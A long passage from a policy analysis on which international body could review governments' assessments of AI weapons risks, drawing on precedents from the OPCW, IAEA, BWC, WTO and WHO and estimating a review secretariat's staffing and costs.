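In August, Guthrie heard individual diplomats, though not whole delegations, wonder aloud whether to look for a different forum if the December session fails. He named the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, as the obvious choice. He argued that its remit would cover investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice that investigators need. The Protocol also has no equivalent of the BWC's article on sharing peaceful technology, so negotiators would not have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation mechanism.

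The second point is attractive because the argument over technology and export controls has nothing to do with whether a biology trial was sound. Governments could also choose a voting rule instead of inheriting one.

The Protocol is still a poor fit for AI assessments. It deals with what states do to each other in war and does not ban developing or possessing the weapons. Neither a private person who used a chatbot to grow a pathogen nor a government that failed to stop him would break any of its rules. Advisers working under the Protocol might study how to recognise a pathogen designed with AI, which would help investigators after an attack, but State A's assessment concerns the stage before anyone has made anything.

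The Protocol has no staff, budget or regular meetings, so its parties would have to create all of these. Governments willing to do that much work could instead write a new agreement on AI assessments that covers chemical, nuclear and cyber risks as well as biological ones.

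## The case for a new secretariat, independent or shared between existing bodies

State A's file covers chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks. None of the UN Panel, the Network, the OPCW or a BWC body could currently receive and examine all of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs specialists in nuclear material and in radioactive sources usable in a dirty bomb, but no treaty organisation deals with cyber weapons.

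A new secretariat could review a state's whole assessment, so a single team would settle questions of method that separate reviewers might answer differently. For example, chemists might accept a low limit on computing power because a model needs little of it to write a synthesis plan, while reviewers of the cyber chapter would probably object because an agent may work for hours before it breaks into anything. A single team could also notice that State A had called a doubling of success "little uplift" in its biology chapter and "considerable uplift" in its cyber chapter, which separate bodies reading one chapter each would miss.

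The founders could also write rules that other candidates lack, entitling the secretariat to receive unpublished files and publish findings about named states, and barring reviewers who work for a testing institute under review. They could reverse the consensus rule, as the World Trade Organization did in 1995. Its members adopt a dispute panel's report unless a party appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Under such a rule, State A could not block the finding on its biology trial.

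WTO members still needed consensus to appoint appeal judges, however, and the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new cases. A government that loses a case can now stall the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot sit. The founders of a review secretariat would have to remove the veto from the appointment of reviewers as well as from the approval of reports. Starting a new body would not guarantee good rules, because the governments negotiating them would be the same ones that have argued over bracketed text in Geneva.

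### What the proposals for an AI agency would let it examine

Writers on AI governance have proposed new international agencies since at least 2023, mostly for more ambitious jobs than reviewing national assessments. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, called for something like the IAEA that could inspect AI systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards, but only for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. They suggested that companies first follow such rules voluntarily and that individual countries then adopt them. The agency's inspectors would examine AI systems directly and treat a government's own assessment as secondary.

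*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, is closer to the problem of State A's file. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Its auditors would check whether a government's regulation of civilian AI met international minimum standards. Other governments could refuse goods made using AI from an uncertified country. The proposal is modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee air travel safety.

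This design would review governments, as a review of weapons-risk assessments would. But it needs agreed minimum standards, which do not exist for weapons-risk testing, and it penalises governments for a bad result. A government that could lose exports because of what reviewers found in its secret annex would have a strong reason to disclose less there. State A would have less to fear from being candid if the review led only to published criticism.

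Lewis Ho and colleagues compared several possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), including a governance organisation that would set standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended creating the UN Panel, considered an international AI agency in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) but decided against recommending one for the time being. It thought states might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. In the meantime, it wanted a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

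Supporters of an agency can argue that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 brought that moment closer. The case for a review secretariat doesn't depend on that argument. The secretariat would not inspect companies or withhold certificates, so it would need far fewer powers than the agencies in these proposals, and governments should find it easier to accept.

### Three ways to set one up

**An organisation with its own treaty** would have the strongest legal position. It could employ staff, sign contracts and hold files beyond the reach of its host country's courts. Its members could promise to punish their own citizens for leaking another state's secrets, and could require each other to submit assessments. But each government would have to ratify the treaty, often with its parliament's approval, and the negotiators would have to choose how many ratifications bring it into force. Too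 strict a requirement can delay a treaty for decades. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years later some still have not.

**A small unit under a General Assembly resolution.** The Assembly has already created a unit that handles confidential material about a named state without that state's consent. In December 2016 it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a body to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria. Syria and Russia objected but could not stop it. The body's first head took up the post in 2017.

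The precedent is less useful for AI than it looks. Investigators of crimes in Syria could turn to witnesses, other governments and private organisations, but the record of State A's biology trial exists only in State A, so a unit could not review it without State A's cooperation. The UN also cannot prosecute an employee who leaks a secret, only discipline that person and refer the case to a national government. Funding would be tight too, since the General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent.

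Existing bodies could staff a joint unit. The IAEA and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization have run a joint centre on nuclear techniques in farming since 1964, which shows that such an arrangement can last. The UN Panel's secretariat also combines staff from several parts of the UN.

A joint unit for AI reviews might borrow two chemists from the OPCW, a nuclear engineer from the IAEA, a virologist from the World Health Organization and AI testers from the national institutes. The OPCW and the IAEA would each need their member states to approve a formal agreement. The Network cannot sign agreements, so the unit would need a separate one with each institute. The partners would then choose one organisation to employ the staff and keep the files, and its secrecy rules would apply to everyone. If they chose the OPCW, State A would be sending its nuclear and cyber chapters to an organisation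 with no mandate to receive them, unless the agreement supplied one. The biology chapter would also have weak support, since the BWC's four-person support unit has nobody to lend.

Joint units depend on the support of whoever authorised them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The investigators named the Syrian government in several cases. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate, and the unit closed. A unit created by agreement between secretariats would not need the Security Council's approval, but any partner could withdraw its staff after an unwelcome finding.

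### Delay, and how long founders have taken

The most common objection to a new body is that it would take too long to set up. Some past bodies were set up quickly and others slowly, and much depends on what the founders ask members to accept.

| Organisation | Proposed | Text signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 |
| OPCW | Negotiated in Geneva through the 1980s | January 1993 | April 1997 |
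| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | July 2026 | Ratifications under way in November 2026 |

The IAEA was established three years and eight months after President Eisenhower proposed it to the General Assembly, but its early powers were modest. Its governing board approved the first inspection rules only in 1961, and most states had no duty to accept inspection of all their nuclear material until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. An AI secretariat could likewise open quickly and then wait years for national assessments to review.

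Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention spent more than a decade on a text that set out what governments must declare and how inspectors would check it, so the OPCW had substantive work from its first day. The treaty needed 65 ratifications and a further 180 days to enter into force, which happened more than four years after signature.

The World AI Cooperation Organization was set up much faster. The Chinese government proposed it on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and the signing came ten days short of a year later. Its founders asked members for little that was hard to give. A review agreement would require more than that, but much less than the Chemical Weapons Convention, since no inspectors would enter factories. About two to four years seems a reasonable guess for a treaty among willing states, and every model in State A's first draft would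 be obsolete by the time it took effect.

Founders can partly remedy this by starting work before the treaty is in force. A preparatory commission in The Hague spent the four years after 1993 hiring and training inspectors for the future OPCW. The commission for the nuclear test ban treaty already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, although the treaty is still not in force. Signatories of an AI review agreement could likewise set up a provisional office within months, agree on a template and try it out on open-weight models, where nobody has secrets to protect. Testing methods also change more slowly than models, so a reviewer's advice that State A should plot success against several limits on computing power would still be useful after the tested model had gone out of date.

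Ratification can be slow even for a treaty that requires little of its parties. The European Union signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on 5 September 2024 and ratified it twenty months later, on 15 May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no ratification by Andorra, Georgia, Iceland or Israel, which signed on the same day as the EU.

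### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) already has a founding agreement, so governments could ask it to host the reviews. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the organisation at the annual AI conference in Shanghai. A senior Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu, said at the time that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

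Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, promotes international cooperation and governance, and aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

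The fullest outside account of the agreement comes from SESEC, a European project that follows China's standards policy. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and it may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. WAICO has three priorities:

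- building up members' AI capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI products and services with suppliers, and encouraging open-source development
- supporting the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact

None of these involves examining a member's conduct. The list also omits drafting guidelines, which Ma had named as the first task. Its commitment to mitigating risk and promoting safe AI could support a programme on testing, but any member could cite the organisation's emphasis on respect for national sovereignty to argue against being examined.

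Eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony, bringing the membership to 37. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed together on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Most members are in Asia and Africa, and they include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Neither the United States nor any EU country is a member, and only Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network.

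China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify, that WAICO now had 38 founding members, and that work to bring it into operation was continuing (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia followed, and Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that the foreign ministry would notify China. Neither government's announcement gave a date for entry into force.

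WAICO could perhaps review State A's file if State A were Brazil or Kenya. The Council could create a working group of experts from members and observers, and a member could volunteer its assessment. Chinese laboratories and universities have many people who understand AI testing, so the group would have the skills it needed but would depend heavily on China for them. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities of their own, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation or in practice adopt Chinese-led standards. A Brazilian or Kenyan file would almost certainly include an assessment of a Chinese open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, and that question would matter most when the group had to judge it.

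Kenya, a member of both groups, could test the idea cheaply. It could write an assessment according to the Network's 2026 guidance, submit it to a WAICO working group and ask one of the Network's institutes to comment on the same text. If the reviewers agreed on the evidence, other governments would learn that experts on both sides of the political divide can agree on the quality of a test. Any disagreements would show negotiators what a common template has to settle.

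WAICO is a poor prospect for reviewing files from countries outside it, because a non-member government would have no vote on how WAICO handled its secret annex. WAICO could still be a useful partner for a joint unit, because it could train people from countries that have no testing institute. China has offered developing countries 5,000 places for AI training, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), the programme notes of a Tsinghua University podcast. Using even a few dozen of those places to teach people to read test records would widen the pool of reviewers, who now come mainly from the Network's members and from AI companies.

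### Fifteen people and about $6.5 million a year

Suppose thirty states join and the secretariat reviews each one every three years, or ten reviews a year. Each review has six outside experts, one each for virology, chemistry, nuclear engineering, network security, statistics and AI testing. That is two fewer than State A's original panel of eight, because permanent staff would check the test records. At 15 days each, the experts would spend a combined 90 days on each review and 900 days a year on all ten.

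Two permanent case officers each spend 60 days on a review. They check the file against the template, arrange access to the secret annex, organise the questions, and edit the report. Ten reviews take 1,200 staff-days, or about five and a half full-time posts at 220 working days a year.

The secretariat would also need translators. If half the files are in a language the reviewers do not share, staff must translate five files of 200 pages a year. Translating ten 30-page reports into the other five official UN languages would add 1,500 pages. At five pages a day, this work would take 500 days, or about 2.3 posts. Some of these translators would need security clearance, because the secretariat could not send a secret annex to a commercial agency.

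Under the UN's published salary scale, a mid-career specialist (grade P-4) has a net base salary of very roughly $85,000 to $110,000 a year. In Geneva, a cost-of-living supplement adds about three-quarters of that, and pension contributions, health insurance, and family and travel allowances bring the employer's cost to around $250,000. The table uses this figure for every post, although a director would cost more and a clerk less. The other prices in the table are also assumptions.

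| Item | Assumption | Cost a year, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Case officers | 5.5 posts | 1.38 |
| Translators | 2.3 posts | 0.58 |
| Security | 3 posts for the file registry, computers and reading room | 0.75 |
| Management | 4 posts: a head, a lawyer, a finance officer and someone to run the roster | 1.00 |
| Experts' fees | 900 days at $800 | 0.72 |
| Experts' travel | 60 trips at $6,000 | 0.36 |
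| Secure rooms and computers | Fixed sum | 1.00 |
| Overheads | 13 per cent of the above | 0.75 |
| Total | About 15 posts | 6.54 |

That is about $650,000 a review, or about $220,000 a year for each of the thirty states if they paid equal shares. The American testing centre spends $10 million, 50% more than the secretariat would. The estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction. Governments might lend experts for free, which would save most of the fees but make the reviewers look less independent. Strict secrecy rules could double the cost of rooms and computers. Rerunning even a few of a government's tests would require laboratories and a much larger budget.

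The three-year cycle is the weakest assumption, given how fast the models change. Reviewing all thirty states every year would take 2,700 expert-days and 3,600 case-officer days, and would raise the total to about $13 million. That is three times as many reviews for twice the money, because the managers, security staff and secure rooms would already be there. But it would also take the equivalent of twelve full-time specialists a year from a small profession. A cheaper compromise would be a full review every three years, with a short update in between whenever a state's testers found that a new model had changed their conclusions.

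### Duplication and the choice of forum

Critics of new institutions complain that governments already have too many. A ministry that sends declarations to the OPCW and confidence-building forms to Geneva would have another set of papers to prepare. AI testers would also have less time for their main work, since an expert from AISI could not test models while reviewing State A's file.

No body reviews governments' AI assessments today, so a new secretariat's reviews would not duplicate existing work. It would cover some of the same subjects as other bodies, but the founders could limit that overlap by agreement. If OPCW chemists had already regraded the plans in State A's chemical trial, the secretariat could accept their result and spend its chemist's 15 days on something else. It could adopt the Network's guidance as the first draft of its template and leave summaries of the science to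 the UN Panel. The founders could also address the fear of a permanent bureaucracy with nothing to do by having the treaty expire after two review cycles unless members renewed it, though this might make good staff harder to hire.

A harder objection to answer is that governments often prefer whichever forum gives them the most votes or the friendliest chair, and the rivalry between the United States and China makes this likely with AI. If there were two review secretariats, a state could send its file to the more lenient one and announce that international experts had approved it. Each secretariat would then have a reason to be lenient, much as an auditor does when the company it audits chooses and pays it.

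Defenders of a new secretariat can reply that governments can already shop around for a lenient reviewer, since the Network and WAICO have almost separate memberships and either could start reviewing files now if its members agreed. A single body with founders from both groups would leave less room for this than two rival ones. If founders from both groups cannot agree, a common template would still help, because readers could compare a lenient review with a strict one question by question. A rule that each review team include someone from outside the state's own grouping, with the right to publish a dissent, would also help.

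## From summarising science to judging a named state

No candidate host currently has the power to publish a finding that State A's biology trial fails to support its conclusion. States could grant that power by rewriting a mandate or founding a new body, but some governments think an expert body should never have it. They argue that such a body's authority depends on never assessing individual states, because a government that expects criticism will withhold information and money and call everything the experts write political. Russia took this view in June 2018, when other states wanted the OPCW to identify the users of chemical weapons. It objected to anything that would politicise the organisation and deepen the divisions within it, according to the Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018).

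Others think a review changes nothing unless it names states. If the reviewers wrote only that "some governments" give models too little computing power, State A's ministers could assume the reviewers meant someone else. Fournier-Tombs makes a milder version of this argument in her Global Observatory article. She argues that the UN Panel would need analysis of individual countries as well as a global summary to learn whether a country's AI rules protect its people.

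### Five steps from a summary to a verdict

The two camps argue about the ends of a range, and there are three useful steps in between.

| Step | Legal authority | Right of reply | Who settles the text | Exposure of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General synthesis | A mandate to summarise research | Any government may comment, but none has a case to answer | The experts, or governments line by line | Low |
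| Advice at a state's request | The request itself, under a general clause on technical help | The state reads the advice first and chooses what to publish | The experts or the head of the secretariat | Low, unless the state quotes them selectively |
| Private review | An agreement to submit files and answer questions | A written reply goes to the other participating governments with the review | The reviewers | Moderate, since those governments know who they are |
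| Published review of an assessment's quality | An explicit power to make and publish state-specific findings | The host publishes the reply with the review | The reviewers, with no veto for the state | High |
| Finding of non-compliance | A binding duty, and a body with the power to rule on it | Formal notice, a deadline and a chance to put things right | Governments, usually by vote | Highest, since the evidence may support sanctions or prosecutions |

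Even a summary of scientific findings can make governments feel judged. In 2014, governments approving a summary by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change removed graphs that grouped emissions by countries' income, after some governments objected to this.

Advising a state at its request needs little new law, because that state has consented. But the advice may concern a different state. OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which Russia opposed, lets a government investigating a chemical attack on its territory ask the Director-General for experts to help identify the culprit, who may have acted for another country (paragraph 20). State A could likewise ask for help assessing a model from State B, and State B would face a judgement it had never agreed to.

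In a private review, State A gives up control over who reads the result. Publication would add voters, investors, journalists and rival governments to the readers, giving State A much more reason to fight over each sentence. The founding text would therefore have to remove State A's veto before publication. The reviewers would also need protection, for instance by signing as a group and having legal immunity for what they write as reviewers.

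Of these steps, only a finding of non-compliance requires a rule that the state has broken. A reviewer can, for example, call a trial weak without saying that anyone had a duty to run a better one.

### Experts report and governments decide

The OPCW and the IAEA have both judged named states. In both organisations, governments made the judgement, using facts that the staff had established.

On 27 June 2018 the Conference gave the OPCW's staff the power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records Russia, China, India, Iran and South Africa among the 24 opponents. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. Its fifth report (OPCW, 2026) explains that the team establishes facts on the standard of "reasonable grounds" and has no authority to make final findings of non-compliance.

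Member states made those findings, and they did so slowly. In April 2020, the team published its first report, which covered three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to account for the attacks and declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference of all members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* (2021) reports that the vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and that members had never before used the treaty's article on sanctions.

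At the IAEA, inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to a board of 35 governments. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which sets the rules under which inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The passage quoted in Deccan Herald (2025) concerns Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites.

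This division of labour seems to give scientists some protection from disputes over judging states. The Scientific Advisory Board took no part in the findings on Syria. China voted against the 2018 decision, yet seven years later it hosted the Board's AI working group, when it could easily have stayed away. This suggests that judging states does not always ruin scientific cooperation in the same organisation.

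A host for AI reviews could copy the arrangement. Its reviewers would report on State A's evidence, and a separate committee of governments would decide whether to act on their report. The UN Panel has no such committee, so its scientists would take all the blame for an unwelcome finding.

### What the OPCW paid for the power

The new power caused a budget dispute at the OPCW before anyone had used it. According to McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, the states that had opposed the June 2018 decision then opposed the parts of the 2019 budget that paid for it. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5 for the budget, with 8 abstentions. Approval needs two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so the budget fell one vote short.

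The full Conference still passed it in November, by 99 votes to 27 with 18 abstentions, after voting down three amendments from Iran and Russia. Members also rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal for a working group to review the plans for carrying out the June decision. The treaty's five-yearly review conference, held the same month, ended without an agreed report, mainly because members disagreed over what to say about Syria.

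Some 17 months before the team published a finding, the members were fighting over whether the OPCW should have the power at all.

Open opposition shrank after the team published findings. According to The Trench, 24 states voted against in June 2018 and 15 in April 2021. Botswana and the Philippines changed from no to yes, and no state changed from yes to no. The treaty still has as many members as it had at the end of 2018.

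But abstentions rose from 27 to 34, and from 7 to 16 among African members. Eight states, including India and South Africa, went from opposing to abstaining. The Trench saw this as the biggest future risk, since governments in the global South might come to see such votes as a quarrel between East and West and stop supporting either side. Losing their support would hurt an organisation that works mainly by consent, even if every vote passed.

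The OPCW had little Syrian cooperation left to lose. In October 2025 its Executive Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government, according to OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, so the obstruction began at about the time Syria joined the treaty in 2013, well before the OPCW could assign blame.

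The suspension did not make Assad's government more helpful either. In June 2024 the team invited it to submit evidence on a 2016 chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita and got no answer. The next government gave investigators full access, the first Syrian cooperation the team had received. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states. The change of government brought the cooperation that the finding had not, although the suspension may have given the new leaders a reason to show quickly that they were different.

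### Why Iran's case is hard to read

The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, and by July Iran had passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. This looks like the clearest evidence that judging a state drives it away, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in the weeks between, so it is unclear how much the finding contributed to the suspension.

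Iran responded to the vote at once, saying it would open a new uranium enrichment facility "in a secure location" and was planning other measures, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). The following day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. The July law cited security concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Because of the war, nobody can say how Iran would have responded to the finding alone.

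Cooperation was also poor before the finding. In its June 2025 resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board listed five earlier resolutions, the first from June 2020, that had called on Iran to cooperate fully. Board members who favoured a finding could fairly say they had tried gentler steps for five years.

A later episode is better evidence of retaliation. Iran and the agency had agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran formally cancelled the agreement after the board passed another resolution in November 2025, urging Iran to apply its safeguards fully and account for its enriched uranium. The board had only called on Iran to do what it was already bound to do, which shows that governments at war can treat even mild criticism as a hostile act.

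In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), the Iranian ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and said that military attacks had made safe inspections impossible. The United States, which was at war with Iran, was one of the four governments that proposed the resolution. Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites two months later.

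The IAEA therefore lost much of its access in the country where it needed access most, though the finding was at most one cause. Iran did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, and says it will keep its obligations while it remains a party. A review body could draw the modest lesson that a government imposing trade sanctions on a state should not be the one that proposes to act on the reviewers' report about that state.

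### A complaint with no finding

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can hear an accusation against another member, but nobody has the power to decide it. Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty through laboratories in Ukraine and asked for a formal consultation under Article V. Eighty-nine member states took part in the meeting, which opened on 26 August 2022 and resumed from 5 to 9 September.

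The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) sets out the procedure. The members met in private, with no broadcast and no summary records, although any state could have its papers published. Russia presented its questions on 5 September, the two accused governments answered over two days, and 42 states gave their views on 7 September. The accused had ample opportunity to reply, but no independent experts examined the evidence. The members worked by consensus, so the accuser and the accused could each block a conclusion. The members recorded that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome.

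Eight states gave Russia's claims limited support, and more than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine, according to *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The meeting could not turn that majority into a finding, so the United States and Ukraine were not formally cleared. Russia then went to the UN Security Council, which in November declined to adopt its draft resolution for an investigation, according to UNODA. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* describes how Russia next tried to have its demand for further investigation written into the final document of the treaty's review conference.

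Members had used the procedure only once before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spraying a crop-eating insect from an aircraft. That meeting also ended inconclusively, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*.

The BWC's members kept cooperating after the 2022 consultation. Three months later they agreed by consensus to begin talks on science advice and verification, which were still going on in December 2026. The BWC kept its members by deciding nothing at the consultation, but this left two governments unable to clear their names. State A could face the same problem. If a rival accused it of hiding a dangerous model, a body with no power to make findings could not defend State A's assessment.

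### Scores that countries ask for

In public health, governments invite foreign experts to grade them and allow the results to be published. The International Health Regulations require countries to be able to detect and respond to outbreaks. In a Joint External Evaluation, visiting experts measure one country's progress in 19 technical areas, from laboratories to emergency planning. WHO's *Joint External Evaluation* page, updated in May 2026, lists each country's visit, with space for its scores and report. Eritrea and Zimbabwe received visits in the summer of 2025.

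In Vanuatu's joint external evaluation, eleven experts from nine countries and eight organisations met national specialists and made site visits in Port Vila from 16 to 20 June 2025. The two groups then agreed on the scores and on priorities for improvement, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2026). Laos volunteered for a second evaluation, under a method revised to take account of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025). WHO says the Philippines did the same. These requests suggest that neither government felt humiliated by its first evaluation.

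The goodwill exists because a country chooses to take part, its own specialists help set the scores, and it ends up with a list of priorities it can show to its finance ministry or foreign donors. Nobody imposes a penalty for a low score.

The same features weaken the judgement. If State A's testers and the host's reviewers had to agree on every sentence, "The evidence does not support the words 'little uplift'" would probably become "State A could strengthen its conclusion by testing with more computing power". An expert would see the problem, but a minister might not. Countries that expect to do badly can also stay out, as they can with the biological treaty's peer reviews. High scores can mislead too, partly because they measure what a country has and cannot predict how its leaders will use it. The United States scored well in 2016 and later lost more than a million people to Covid-19.

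The evaluations name states and publish the results, and they have not driven governments away. The evaluations are therefore the best evidence against the claim that an expert body must never assess individual countries. They do not show that governments would accept such evaluations without a say in the scores.

### Judging the method and judging the conduct

A body that wanted to publish findings without losing members might judge only the quality of an assessment, not the state's conduct. This would probably be safer, because a government can respond to criticism of a weak trial by fixing it, but can only deny or admit an alleged attack. Every participant could also get a good result, since an honest assessment can report a high danger, and experts in testing are better qualified to discuss sample sizes than a government's intentions.

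None of the four cases tests this directly, because none was purely a review of method, and the closest evidence is mixed. The Iranian case was partly a dispute about the quality of an explanation. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites, and the IAEA's board complained that Iran had repeatedly failed to give "technically credible explanations" for them. This is much like telling State A that its evidence does not support its conclusion. The complaint turned into a finding of non-compliance because Iran had a legal duty to cooperate in explaining the particles. A judgement about method becomes a judgement about conduct when a duty or a penalty depends on it.

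Famine monitoring is a second cautionary example. UN agencies and their partners grade food insecurity in vulnerable countries on a five-level scale, which Fournier-Tombs offers as one model for assessing AI risk country by country. The grades describe hunger without saying who caused it, but a government that has told its people there is no famine can still take them as an accusation. Sudan's government suspended its participation in December 2024, just before a report that famine was spreading there.

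State A could be in the same position. If it allowed a model on the market because its testers found little uplift, reviewers who reject that conclusion are also telling voters that the regulator made a mistake. State A might also have run a weak trial on purpose. The reviewers would then have to decide whether to say so, which would mean judging the state's conduct.

The OPCW report separates factual findings, about who did what, from legal findings, about whether it was wrong, and the OPCW's team makes only factual findings. A similar rule would help reviewers of AI assessments, who could stop one stage earlier. They could write that the testers used a low limit on computing power and that this makes the conclusion unreliable, without saying why the testers chose it.

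So reviewing method is probably safer, but how safe depends mostly on the consequences of the review. If exports depended on it, as they would under the certification scheme that Trager and colleagues proposed, State A would contest a sentence about computing power as hard as Syria contested a finding about chlorine.

### Where AI differs

The last step, judging whether a state has broken a commitment, is not yet possible because states have made no enforceable commitments on AI models. An agreement to submit assessments would create the first such commitment. A state could then break it by submitting nothing or by leaving out a model it knew to be dangerous. The founders would be wise to have a committee of governments handle such cases, so that the experts who review the trials do not also have to decide which states have broken the agreement.

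The right of reply is also more complicated than for a finding about a state's uranium, which concerns only that state. State B and the company that made the model would also want to answer a finding about State A's biology chapter. A practical rule would give State B and the company a short period to correct facts about the model, and let only State A reply to the criticism of its trial.

Reviewers in this field may depend less on the state's cooperation than nuclear inspectors do, at least for some models. The OPCW's team investigated Kafr Zeita for months without help from the Syrian government, using samples, satellite images and witnesses, and its final report draws on more than 15,600 files. If State A withdrew after a bad review of its work on an open-weight model, other institutes could still run the test themselves. They could not do so with a model that stays on a company's servers,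 so State A's withdrawal would end outside scrutiny.

Delay would do more harm. The team published its report on Kafr Zeita more than nine years after the attack, which is acceptable when the aim is to hold someone responsible. But even in the eight or nine months that Laos and Vanuatu waited for their reports, a newer model would replace one such as GLM-5.2.

Publishing a review could also help attackers. Nobody can start an epidemic by reading that a country's laboratories are slow to identify a virus, but if reviewers reported that State A had overlooked a hole in a popular model's safeguards, attackers would know which model to try. Reviewers would have to leave such details out, which would make it harder for readers to judge whether the criticism was fair. The OPCW's Kafr Zeita report offers a partial solution. Its public version has names and some paragraphs blacked out, and the missing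 paragraphs are in a classified annex that every member state can read. For AI, sharing the details with every member state might still be too risky.

AI reviews also depend on a small number of states. The OPCW could work without Syria's cooperation, and the IAEA still inspects most of the world while Iran keeps it out of the bombed sites. But if a host for AI reviews lost the United States or China over one harsh paragraph, it would lose much of what its founders wanted it to examine. This is a strong argument for starting with private reviews and publishing only after each government has been through one.

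Governments working on AI have one advantage over the states that met in The Hague in 2018. Chemical attacks in Syria had by then continued for years, and the decision named Syria, so states voting on the OPCW's new power were also voting on Assad and his Russian ally. No government has yet had a weapons-risk assessment reviewed, so states could write the rules for findings before they know which of them the findings will embarrass. They could also agree to publish the first round of reviews on the same day, so that no country has to go first.

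## Who could be trusted with the files

A government may accept that reviewers can criticise it by name and still refuse to show them its evidence. Most of State A's evidence is in the 40-page secret annex. Before sending the annex anywhere, State A's officials would ask who would read it, where the copies would go and what would happen to a reader who leaked it.

They would have different worries about different pages. Some pages of a serious assessment would help a weapon-maker, especially the models' best answers and the graders' notes on them, because a grader who explains why a plan would fail also shows what to fix. That information stays dangerous for decades.

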